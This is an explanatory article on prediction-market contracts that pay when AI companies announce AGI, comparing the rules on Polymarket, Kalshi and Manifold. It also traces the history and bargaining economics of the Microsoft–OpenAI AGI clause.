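# Prediction markets on AI companies announcing or contractually declaring AGI

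## What does it mean to bet on an AGI announcement?

A prediction market is an online exchange where people trade contracts on whether a future event will happen. On the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, traders bet on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) company will say that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Some contracts name one company, such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and others cover any company. All of them pay based on what a company says, so a trader can be right about when AGI will arrive and still lose the bet.

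### How an event contract works

These contracts are derivatives, meaning financial contracts whose value depends on something outside them, as the value of a wheat future depends on the price of wheat. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, uses the term "event contract" for a derivative on the outcome of an event, usually with an all-or-nothing payoff. It has used the term since at least 2008, according to *Prediction Markets* (2026), its notice asking for public comment.

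Suppose a contract covers whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 1 January 2027, and a Yes share costs 12 cents. The buyer gains 88 cents if OpenAI makes a qualifying announcement in time, because the share then pays $1, and otherwise loses the 12 cents. Someone else has paid 88 cents for a No share, which pays $1 if the deadline passes without such an announcement. The two stakes add up to the $1 that the winner collects, so the venue doesn't have to put up any money. A new contract has no price until two such buyers appear. On Polymarket, the first trade happens when one person's offer for Yes and another's offer for No add up to $1, which the system converts into one share of each kind.

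Neither trader has to wait for the deadline. If an executive hints at an announcement and the price of Yes rises to 20 cents, the first buyer can sell for an 8-cent profit, even if no announcement ever comes.

People read the price as a probability because of simple arithmetic. If p is the chance of an announcement, a Yes share bought at 12 cents gains an average of 88p − 12(1 − p) cents, or 100p − 12, which is positive only if p is above 12%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% expects to make 8 cents a share by buying Yes, while someone who puts it at 5% expects to make 7 cents a share by holding No. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance. In a liquid market, people therefore commonly take a Yes contract trading at 60 cents to mean a 60% chance (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026).

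In an illiquid market, the displayed price can differ from what a trader pays. Polymarket normally shows the midpoint between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will accept, but if the gap exceeds 10 cents, it shows the last trade instead. If the best bid is 9 cents and the best offer is 15, the site shows 12%. Anyone who wants a Yes share immediately pays 15 cents, a quarter more than the displayed price.

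### The three venues

US exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025, according to the CFTC. Most of the trading is unrelated to technology. Sport reportedly accounts for more than 85% of the volume on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Polymarket, which Shayne Coplan founded in New York in 2020, runs on cryptocurrency. Traders pay in a digital token that the company ties to the dollar, and a public blockchain called Polygon records who holds which shares. Polymarket says users keep custody of their own funds and trade with one another, never against the house. The blockchain doesn't record what OpenAI has said, so someone has to supply that information. For most event questions, Polymarket uses an "oracle" called UMA. A person proposes an outcome and backs it with a deposit, others may challenge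 it, and holders of UMA's own token vote if the dispute persists. Polymarket also warns traders that a market's title only describes the question, while the written rules determine who gets paid.

Kalshi takes ordinary dollars and operates under US financial regulation. Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara founded it in 2018, and in November 2020 the CFTC (2020) made it a "designated contract market", the same legal category as an established futures exchange. Built In's *What Is Kalshi?* calls it the first federally regulated exchange dedicated to trading on future events, though the CFTC dates its first designation of a prediction market to 2004, when it approved a company called HedgeStreet. Kalshi may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and it must monitor its markets for signs of manipulation. It doesn't need the regulator's approval for each new question,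 because an exchange can certify in writing that a contract complies with the law and open trading as soon as one business day later. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* uses an example similar to an AGI announcement, whether a company will launch a product by the end of the year, with Yes at 70 cents and No at 30.

Manifold, which Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett started in December 2021, uses play money. New users receive 1,000 units of a currency called mana, which they can bet but cannot convert into cash. Anyone can write a question, and its author normally decides the answer. Authors can use their own judgement, so they can ask questions that no exchange could list, such as whether they will enjoy some experience. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Under their guidelines, they should correct a blatantly wrong outcome but leave alone one that is defensible,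 "even if poorly". Manifold says its forecasts are nevertheless well calibrated because traders compete for reputation. This is the company's own claim, but it publishes its record for anyone to check.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition would first have to decide what several of its terms mean. "Most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so a system that runs entirely on a computer might not qualify, however well it writes software. OpenAI also didn't specify how much human supervision a "highly autonomous" system may still need.

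OpenAI has also varied its wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AI systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* defined AGI as human level or beyond across a wide range of tasks, so a system that only equals people would qualify, while the Charter requires it to outperform them.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), collects the successive wordings of the clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, for years its largest investor. According to documents that the technology news site The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement between the companies treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

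A system could easily meet one definition without meeting the other. A company could earn $100 billion from a very good coding assistant that is useless at most other work. A system that outperformed people at nearly everything might earn its maker little if three rivals sold something equally good and competed the price down. An accountant could apply the profit test and an economist might attempt the Charter's, but no scientific body has the standing to choose between them.

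### Capability, announcement and declaration

Without an agreed test for AGI, people tend to confuse three events that have no fixed connection. A system may reach some level of capability. A company may announce AGI, meaning it says publicly that it has achieved it. The parties to a contract may declare AGI, meaning they use an agreed procedure to reach a formal finding that changes their rights. From October 2025, the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement included such a procedure, under which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. The two companies ended the arrangement on 27 April 2026.

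Any of these events can happen without the others. A laboratory might train a system that meets the Charter's definition but not announce it, out of caution or for commercial reasons. A chief executive might claim AGI for a product that most researchers wouldn't consider AGI. Under the profit test, OpenAI and Microsoft could in principle have agreed, based on financial projections, that the threshold was met, without a press release or a recent technical breakthrough. An offhand claim in an interview might have settled a bet without starting any procedure between the two companies.

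Traders have confused announcements, contractual declarations and actual capability. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* was set to resolve Yes if OpenAI or one of its top executives made the claim that year. One commenter reasoned that Yes was probably years away because OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that the company only had to claim it, and added that what OpenAI was then hinting at was not AGI as many people would define it. The first commenter was thinking of a contractual declaration, and the second's added remark was about capability, but the bet depended only on an announcement.

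Published odds need the same care. In a column that appears to date from late 2025, Rocket Drew of The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, and that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The first forecast is about an announcement by one company and the second is about the state of technology, so they can't be read as near-term and long-term forecasts of the same thing.

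### Why the contracts follow announcements

People who write these contracts have a practical reason to base them on a company's statement. In the comments under Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at ... or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, one user offered to set up another market but said it would "need something that's publicly observable", since nobody could run a market on AGI that a company had achieved internally and kept secret. A statement has a date, an author and a wording, which outsiders can look up and compare with the rules. Kalshi's rules for its contract on any company, as reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, require the company to say explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" do not count.

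Whether AGI exists is harder to settle than whether a company has announced it. A market on the former needs a judge and a definition that the losing side will accept. Manifold can host such questions because its users have agreed to rely on the question creator's judgement and have only play money, called mana, at stake. Strangers betting thousands of dollars are less likely to accept that arrangement. A contract could instead name a test score, or a profit figure as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Either would be measurable, but traders would then be betting on the score or the profit, and whether it amounts to AGI would remain disputed.

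The drawback of betting on announcements is that the company controls the event. A handful of people at OpenAI can decide whether a sentence appears on its website by 31 December. They might publish it early to impress investors, hold it back to avoid regulators, or lose interest in the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the principles Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published that April focused less on a future AGI than the Charter had and more on present concerns. If a company stops talking about AGI, every Yes share can end up worthless, however good its systems become.

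The same price can reflect very different views of AI capability. If c is the chance that a company has a system that deserves to be called AGI by the deadline, a is the chance that it makes the announcement if it has one, and b is the chance that it makes the announcement if it doesn't, then the chance of an announcement is c × a + (1 − c) × b. One trader may think capability likely (c = 60%) but expect the company to stay quiet (a = 20%, b = 0), which gives 12%. Another may think capability unlikely (c = 10%), expect a company that has AGI to say so (a = 75%), and allow a 5% chance of a false announcement (b = 5%), which gives 7.5% + 4.5% = 12%. Both would pay 12 cents for a share, although their estimates of c differ by a factor of six.

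One of the CFTC's concerns in spring 2026 was "sensitive events under the control of small groups or individuals", according to *CFTC Prediction Markets* (2026) by the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses. The rule that the CFTC approved on 4 December 2026 is instead about contracts on "enumerated activities", according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). In the underlying statute, these are unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and anything similar that the agency adds. A corporate statement about AGI does not obviously belong on that list.

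Kalshi still has a general duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate. The statute also still requires that the event a contract covers be "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". OpenAI is not a party to a bet between two strangers, so a contract on its announcement can satisfy that condition unless one of the traders has a say in what OpenAI announces.

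## Which contracts are traded, and what must a company say for them to pay?

The AGI contracts on Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold have similar titles, but their rules differ on who must make the statement, which words count, which sources the venue checks and when the deadline falls. The same statement from OpenAI could therefore trigger a payout on one site but not on another.

### Polymarket's yearly question on OpenAI

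Polymarket has run the same question three times, with only the deadline changing, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 and then 2026. The latest version, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025), opened on 28 October 2025. Yes wins if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces" by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. The version with the 2025 deadline was still open when this one opened, so an announcement in November 2025 would have paid Yes holders in both.

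Polymarket's rules don't define AGI, so OpenAI can use any definition it likes. They don't define "official representative" either. The term clearly covers a press officer, and presumably the chief executive at a product launch, but it is less clear whether it covers a board member or a researcher posting on social media. The word "announces" also narrows the rule, since most people wouldn't call a passing remark an announcement, even one from a senior person.

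The rules name official information from OpenAI or its representative as the primary source, and add that "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". The reporting would help if an executive claimed AGI at a closed conference with no public transcript, because several news organisations could establish what the executive said. It could cause trouble if OpenAI published a careful post about getting close to AGI and a dozen outlets reported that it had claimed AGI. The word "primary" suggests that OpenAI's own text should prevail, but Polymarket doesn't specify what happens when the two sources conflict. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, part of a site that compares contract rules on Polymarket and Kalshi, classes the wording as "multiple sources, no tie-break".

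### Kalshi's two contracts

Kalshi certified its OpenAI contract on 5 January 2024 as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", according to the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024). Customers see a different title, "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", which sounds like a question about technology. The one-sentence rule requires OpenAI to announce that "they have attained AGI" by the deadline. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that carries Kalshi's contracts, shows three deadlines in its listing *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*: before 2027, before 2028 and before 2030. An announcement in mid-2027 would trigger payment for the 2028 and 2030 deadlines but not the 2027 one.

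Kalshi uses only OpenAI as its source for verifying the outcome. Its rule has no equivalent of Polymarket's "credible reporting" provision and doesn't mention company representatives, so an executive's remark would count only if Kalshi treated it as OpenAI's own announcement.

Kalshi's filing for another OpenAI contract, submitted 17 days later, suggests how the exchange might approach that. In *Will GPT-4.5 be released by &lt;date&gt;?*, Sottile (2024), writing as Kalshi's head of markets, tied the payout to "press releases and communications from OpenAI" and named OpenAI as the source. The terms also disregard any revision OpenAI makes after the contract expires. If Kalshi used the same template for AGI, a podcast remark would be a weak basis for a Yes, and OpenAI couldn't reverse a Yes by withdrawing a blog post after the contract expired.

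Sottile also settled borderline cases in advance. A test version of GPT-4.5 would count, and so would a release only to paying customers, but a model named GPT-5 would not. The one-sentence AGI rule doesn't cover borderline cases, although people are far more likely to disagree about whether a company has claimed AGI than about whether it has released a numbered product.

Kalshi's contract covering any company has much more detailed rules. Solflare lists it with deadlines before 1 January of 2029, 2030 and 2031. The company must "officially" announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, using either the full term or the abbreviation. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count unless the company also makes the explicit claim. The announcement must come after Kalshi opened the market.

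Kalshi can take its evidence from the company itself, 19 named news organisations, or EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings. A claim in a filing would carry unusual weight because a company that misleads investors there risks legal action.

The any-company contract also covers OpenAI, but it won't necessarily pay whenever the OpenAI contract with the same deadline does, because its rule accepts fewer phrasings. If OpenAI announced an "AGI-level" system in 2028, Kalshi might accept that as an announcement under the one-sentence OpenAI rule, but the any-company rule would exclude it.

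### Three questions on Manifold

A Manifold user based *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* on a prediction that Kevin Roose, a host of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, made with low confidence in the episode of 3 January 2025. Manifold accepted a claim by OpenAI or by a "top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". Naming Altman and co-founder Brockman removes much of the doubt about whose claim counts that Polymarket's "official representative" leaves, and "claims" is an easier test to meet than "announces".

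Manifold's question on GPT-5 was much narrower. For it to resolve Yes, OpenAI had to claim "on release" that GPT-5 had achieved AGI, in a press release, a blog post or a statement from a key executive. A claim made a month later, or about another OpenAI model, would not have counted. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 without making the claim, and the question resolved No the next day. Trading was light, with a total volume of 639 mana.

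Manifold's question on whether OpenAI would "hint at" or claim AGI by the end of 2025 drew far more interest, with about a million mana in trading. It used the Charter's definition of AGI unless OpenAI's board changed that definition. Its creator defined a hint as an official action or statement that amounted to a weak claim of AGI, especially a step that OpenAI had reserved for when it had AGI. The creator promised not to trade, because deciding what counted as a hint would require personal judgement.

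Traders kept returning to the everyday meaning of the word. When OpenAI presented its o3 model with an above-human score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test with "AGI" in its name, one trader on Manifold thought the presentation might count. Another replied that "hint at" had "a very particular meaning in this market" and told people to read the description. Someone else bought Yes and quoted Altman's statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", though Altman was not claiming to have built it.

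| Contract | Who must speak | What they must say or do | Where the evidence comes from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative | Announce that OpenAI has created an AGI | OpenAI first, then a consensus of credible reporting | End of 2024, 2025 or 2026, in separate questions |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | Announce that it has attained AGI | OpenAI | Before 2027, 2028 or 2030 |
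| Kalshi, any company | A listed company, or a private one that passes a press-coverage test | Officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | The company, EDGAR or 19 news organisations | Before 2029, 2030 or 2031 |
| Manifold, claim in 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive | Claim to have achieved AGI | No source named | End of 2025 |
| Manifold, GPT-5 | OpenAI, including key executives | State that GPT-5 has achieved AGI | OpenAI's official communications | The release of GPT-5 |
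| Manifold, hint or claim | OpenAI | Claim AGI, or take a step reserved for AGI | The author's judgement | End of 2025 |

### Keeping out obscure claims

A contract that covers any company needs to define "company". Otherwise, a trader could buy Yes shares cheaply, register a business, put "we have achieved AGI" on its website and demand payment. The trader wouldn't even need to fake a laboratory, since the contract doesn't require working technology. An unknown start-up that sincerely believed it had achieved AGI could also trigger the payout unintentionally.

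Kalshi requires that outsiders can verify a private company's existence and identity, and that at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or profile. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would easily meet these requirements, but a business registered last week would not. The word "company" also seems to exclude universities and government laboratories, so a state programme could publicly announce AGI without the contract resolving to Yes.

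The test still has gaps. Kalshi's wording appears to apply the coverage requirement only to private companies, while "any publicly traded company" qualifies without it. Stock markets include many tiny companies that reporters ignore. One of them could issue a press release claiming AGI to lift its share price, and there would be a reasonable argument that the contract should pay.

Kalshi also doesn't specify when the coverage must appear. Suppose a private start-up that no major outlet has covered claims to have achieved AGI, and Reuters and CNBC each respond with a profile of the founders. The company might then meet the test through coverage that its own claim prompted. The profiles could be entirely sceptical, because the rule requires coverage of the company, not agreement with its claim.

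The contracts that name OpenAI avoid this problem, but whoever settles them must decide whether a statement was made on the company's behalf. That is easy to decide for a press release but hard for an interview.

### Four invented statements

The table applies each rule to four made-up statements to show where the wordings lead to different results. It leaves out the deadlines and uses the most natural reading of each rule, which may differ from what a venue would decide after a dispute.

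| Invented statement | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company | Manifold, claim in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blog: "We have built AGI." | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's chief executive, in an interview: "My personal view is that we already have AGI." | Open to dispute | Probably No | Probably No | Probably Yes |
| OpenAI's launch post: "This model performs at AGI level in most office jobs." | Open to dispute | Open to dispute | No | Up to the author |
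| OpenAI's annual report: "Our autonomous systems now outperform people at most economically valuable work." | Probably No | Probably No | No | Up to the author |

The blog post is as clear as an announcement can be, but a determined No holder could still object that "built" isn't one of the four verbs in Kalshi's any-company rule. That objection ought to fail, because building a system is an ordinary way of developing one. It would fail more quickly on Polymarket, whose rule uses the word "created".

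The contracts differ most on the interview. Manifold's author expected that a claim might come from Altman himself and wrote the rule to include it. On Polymarket, a Yes holder would argue that the chief executive is surely an official representative. A No holder would reply that the words "my personal view" separate the speaker from the company, and that an opinion in an interview isn't an announcement. Both readings are reasonable. Kalshi's two contracts are more likely to resolve No, because one relies on OpenAI for verification and the other requires the company to announce AGI "officially". If OpenAI then put the interview on its own website under the headline "We have AGI", the case for Yes would be much stronger on all four contracts.

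It is clear who is speaking in the launch post, so the dispute would be over the phrase "AGI level". Kalshi's any-company rule explicitly excludes that phrase. The other contracts don't list excluded phrases, so traders would have to argue about whether a model that performs at AGI level is an AGI. The post's restriction to office jobs would help the No side, since AGI usually means competence across most tasks.

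The sentence in the annual report is close to the Charter's definition but never mentions AGI. A reader who knows the Charter could conclude that OpenAI had claimed AGI, but the any-company rule requires the term itself, and the two OpenAI contracts are most naturally read the same way. The sentence would probably be more likely to count under Manifold's hint question than under any contract in the table, because that question adopted the Charter's definition and accepted weak claims. Its creator could have resolved it Yes on this sentence alone.

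### How the 2024 and 2025 questions ended

Polymarket's questions for 2024 and 2025 both appear to have resolved No. In the last recorded trades on the 2025 question, Yes shares sold for 0.1 cents and No shares for 99.9 cents, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket transactions. Kalshi's equivalent contracts both resolved No, each on 1 January of the following year, according to a list by Octagon AI (2026), which publishes automated research on Kalshi's markets.

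The question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2025) was broader, covering every major laboratory. It ran on Metaculus, a site where people make forecasts without betting money, and also resolved No, after 107 forecasters had taken part.

Polymarket trading on whether OpenAI would announce AGI shrank from 2024 to 2025. Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* puts the volume of the 2024 question at $907,000, while Struct's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI in 2024* gives $1 million from 3,032 traders. The two sites may count transactions differently. For 2025, Struct shows $358,000 from about 1,000 traders, roughly 60% less than even the lower 2024 figure. By Struct's figures, the number of traders fell by about two-thirds, while the average volume per trader hardly changed, from about $330 to $360.

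Trading on the question for 2026 started slowly. Polymarket showed a volume of $68,632 in May 2026, after more than six months, and ClearMarket put it at $78,000 in early June.

Volume overstates how much money people risked on the forecast because it counts every trade, including those made after hardly anyone expected a Yes. In one of the last trades on the 2025 question, a trader sold 1,750 No shares at 99.9 cents each. That added about $1,750 to the total, although the buyer stood to gain less than $2.

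### Bets on the Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Contracts on the clause itself appear rare. The Polymarket and Kalshi rules above don't mention a finding by OpenAI's board, a verdict by the expert panel or any change in Microsoft's rights. The closest match is Manifold's hint question, whose author used Microsoft's licence as a way to detect a claim that OpenAI had not made in public.

The idea came from OpenAI's published account of its structure, under which its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property would not cover such a system. The author reasoned that if OpenAI withheld one state-of-the-art system from Microsoft, it would in effect be claiming AGI, even if no executive used the term. Manifold added the condition that the partnership should otherwise stay much the same. Without that condition, a commercial falling-out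 that ended Microsoft's access to everything could have looked like a claim of AGI.

This made the composition of OpenAI's board relevant to the price, and two traders commented on the board rather than on what OpenAI's models could do. When the board shrank from six members to four in November 2023, one trader pointed out that the remaining members would decide whether OpenAI had AGI. After a new board took over, another expected it to set a higher bar for any finding that would cut off Microsoft, because Microsoft had gained influence.

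The question became harder to interpret once traders learned of the reported $100 billion profit test. One trader argued that the question's author had meant the licence as a proxy for whether OpenAI believed it had AGI, and would never have written the question under the later agreement. He asked the others about two hypothetical cases. In the first, OpenAI claims AGI with profits below $100 billion. Another trader thought this was a clear Yes, since the question covered direct claims. In the second, profits pass $100 billion but OpenAI makes no claim and takes no step under the clause. The same trader thought this would be a No, because OpenAI still had to act after meeting the threshold.

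The ordinary announcement contracts would have only partly tracked a formal declaration. If OpenAI had publicly declared AGI while the expert panel still had to verify such declarations, Polymarket's rule would have supported a Yes immediately, even if the panel later rejected the declaration. If OpenAI had sent the declaration to Microsoft in confidence, no announcement would have supported a Yes, even if money and rights were already changing hands.

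The hint question's creator also opened a version with a longer deadline. A direct claim of AGI could still settle such a question, but the licence test stopped applying when the two companies ended the clause.

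## What money and rights have depended on an AGI declaration?

The AGI clause affected more than the licence at issue in Manifold's hint question. From October 2025, a declaration could also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's research methods and its claim to about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Outsiders know the terms mostly from short company announcements and journalists who saw documents, so some details of the earlier versions remain uncertain.

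| Version | Who could declare AGI | Test | Effect of a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | The Charter's definition, with no agreed way to measure it | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI |
| 2023, according to The Information | OpenAI, within a limit agreed with Microsoft | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's later technology |
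| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel verified the declaration | Unpublished | Revenue share, exclusivity and research access would end, but Microsoft could use models and products through 2032 |
| 27 April 2026 | Nobody | None | No effect on payments or on the licence for models and products |

### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI needed money for computing power. OpenAI explained in the announcement, which Willison quotes, that building a product would change its focus, so it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal did not cover AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could make that decision alone.

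Published accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost after a declaration. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become null and void, which might include rights to models that Microsoft was already selling. Futurism, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes that Microsoft would have lost access to future products. If Futurism is right, Microsoft could have kept an older model in its office software while OpenAI sold a better one to a competitor.

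On either account, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, which would have returned its most valuable technology to its sole control. Microsoft benefited from delay because each year without a declaration gave it another generation of models to sell. OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit with a duty to its mission, which offered some protection against a declaration made purely for money. The published terms gave Microsoft no way to challenge a declaration.

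Giving up the rights to AGI was probably an easy concession for Microsoft at the time, according to Reuters' early 2026 column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. If Microsoft's managers saw a 5% chance of AGI during the life of the deal, the concession cost them a twentieth of what those rights would be worth. At a 50% chance, the same concession would cost ten times as much.

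### The $100 billion test

The profit test that the companies agreed in 2023 shifted the advantage towards Microsoft. The $100 billion was the combined maximum profit due to early investors, including Microsoft, so Microsoft would lose access to the technology only when OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay it everything it was due. The companies had not disclosed the agreement when The Information reported on it.

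OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI early, but an impressive demonstration would no longer have been enough to justify doing so. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

The test required only the "ability" to generate these profits. Until OpenAI's audited accounts showed $100 billion in profits, any claim to have passed would have rested on a forecast, which depends on future prices, competitors and computing costs. OpenAI might have argued that a new model would earn the money within ten years, while Microsoft argued that it never would. It is also unclear how the test fitted with the board's power to decide. If the board had the last word, Microsoft might have needed a court to enforce the threshold.

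By the end of 2024, the clause was also making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Microsoft had invested around $13 billion, mostly as credits for its cloud computing service, while OpenAI was promoting data centres that could cost at least $100 billion each. Investors will pay less for a stake in a project if they lose access to the results when it succeeds. OpenAI therefore discussed removing the clause, according to a Financial Times report that Data Center Dynamics summarised. Altman told a New York Times conference that OpenAI's founders had not known how much capital they would need: "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure."

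### Bargaining with an unused clause

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, partly to prepare for a possible share listing, but it needed Microsoft's approval. In June, The Decoder reported, citing The Information, that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, Altman believed that OpenAI was on the verge of being able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could achieve it.

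OpenAI never made a declaration, but the clause still gave it bargaining power because Microsoft had to consider what would happen if it did. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a declaration would save OpenAI $20 billion at Microsoft's expense if a court upheld it, both companies put the chance of that at 30%, and a lawsuit would cost each of them $1 billion. OpenAI would expect to gain 30% × 20 − 1 = $5 billion from declaring AGI, and Microsoft would expect to lose 30% × 20 + 1 = $7 billion. Both would be better off if Microsoft instead made a concession worth between $5 billion and $7 billion. This holds even if neither company believes AGI exists, as long as both think a court might accept that it does.

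The companies might fail to settle if they disagree about OpenAI's chance of winning in court. If OpenAI puts that chance at 60%, it won't accept less than $11 billion, which is 60% of the $20 billion at stake minus its $1 billion in legal costs. If Microsoft puts the chance at 10%, it won't pay more than $3 billion, which is 10% of the stake plus its own $1 billion in legal costs. No payment would satisfy both, even though a lawsuit would cost them a combined $2 billion.

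Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's restructuring made a deal possible. If the restructuring was worth $15 billion to OpenAI, OpenAI would give up a claim it valued at $11 billion to get Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft wouldn't have to pay anything. The companies could also trade smaller concessions, such as letting OpenAI keep the right to declare AGI but making that right less valuable.

Threatening to declare AGI would give OpenAI leverage only if Microsoft thought it might do so. A declaration that most researchers rejected would have embarrassed OpenAI and put it in conflict with its largest investor while it was seeking new ones. Microsoft still worried that OpenAI could declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune.

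The companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025. Microsoft (2025) gave no terms and said only that the two companies were working on a definitive agreement, which they signed by 28 October.

### The expert panel

Under the October agreement, OpenAI kept the right to declare AGI, but the most valuable consequences came to depend on an independent expert panel. In the terms OpenAI (2025) published, only OpenAI declares AGI, so Microsoft apparently couldn't ask the panel to examine a system that OpenAI had chosen not to declare.

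OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research would end then or after 2030, whichever came first. "Research" meant the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, and it included models intended only for internal use. It did not include model architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Microsoft would keep its rights to both. Until AGI, Microsoft would also remain the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

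Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft's licence would not have covered an AGI system. Later terms let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI therefore had less to gain from declaring AGI, but a verified declaration would still end the revenue share it paid Microsoft, which Reuters put at about 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were a hypothetical $50 billion a year, this would save it $10 billion a year.

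Losing the $10 billion in payments would have left Microsoft about $7.3 billion worse off, ignoring tax. The restructuring gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI's shares, so $10 billion that stayed in OpenAI would have added about $2.7 billion to the value of Microsoft's stake. Microsoft still gained from a late declaration, but by less than the full amount of the payments.

The agreement also gave Microsoft a small reason to want an early declaration. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners for the first time, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* described it as a new entrant in the race. But if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before OpenAI declared it, its models had to stay below certain limits on computing power. A declaration would have lifted those limits, though they were so far above what the leading models of the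 time required that Microsoft might never have reached them.

The published terms use different wording for different rights. Exclusivity lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence", the computing limits applied until OpenAI declared AGI, and the revenue share continued until the panel verified it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September, the computing limits on Microsoft would have ended in March, but it would have kept receiving its revenue share until September. The summary doesn't specify whether exclusivity would have ended in March, in September, or earlier, when OpenAI first had the system. The full contract may have been clearer.

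Microsoft and OpenAI had not said who would sit on the expert panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they didn't share a definition. Outsiders also didn't know who would choose and pay the experts, so they couldn't judge how independent the panel would be.

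It is also unclear whether the $100 billion test survived, because the restructuring replaced the early investors' capped claims with ordinary shares. OpenAI says that under the new structure, all stockholders benefit proportionally from any increase in the company's value. The companies could have kept $100 billion as a threshold, but it no longer matched any limit on what investors could receive.

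On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that their own terms had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they didn't give the definition. They added that the revenue share had always included sales through other cloud providers. Any money OpenAI earned through Amazon would therefore increase both what Microsoft received before AGI and what it stood to lose afterwards.

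### Catastrophe bonds and observable triggers

The Reuters column, published before the April amendment, argued that vague terms and huge sums made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. It compared the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to share the cost of rare disasters. Investors buy the bonds and collect interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If the disaster is vaguely defined, the insurer has a reason to argue that it happened, and the investors have a reason to disagree.

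Reuters reports that early catastrophe bonds led to such disputes, including a five-year legal fight between a reinsurer and its bondholders over what the bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. Reuters contrasts these with less concrete triggers, such as the insurance industry's total losses or a government's decision to declare an emergency.

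An observable trigger can still miss the damage the insurer cares about. If a slow storm floods a city but the wind gauge records only moderate speeds, the insurer receives nothing. Insurers can accept this risk because strong winds and heavy losses usually occur together, and decades of records show how often they don't.

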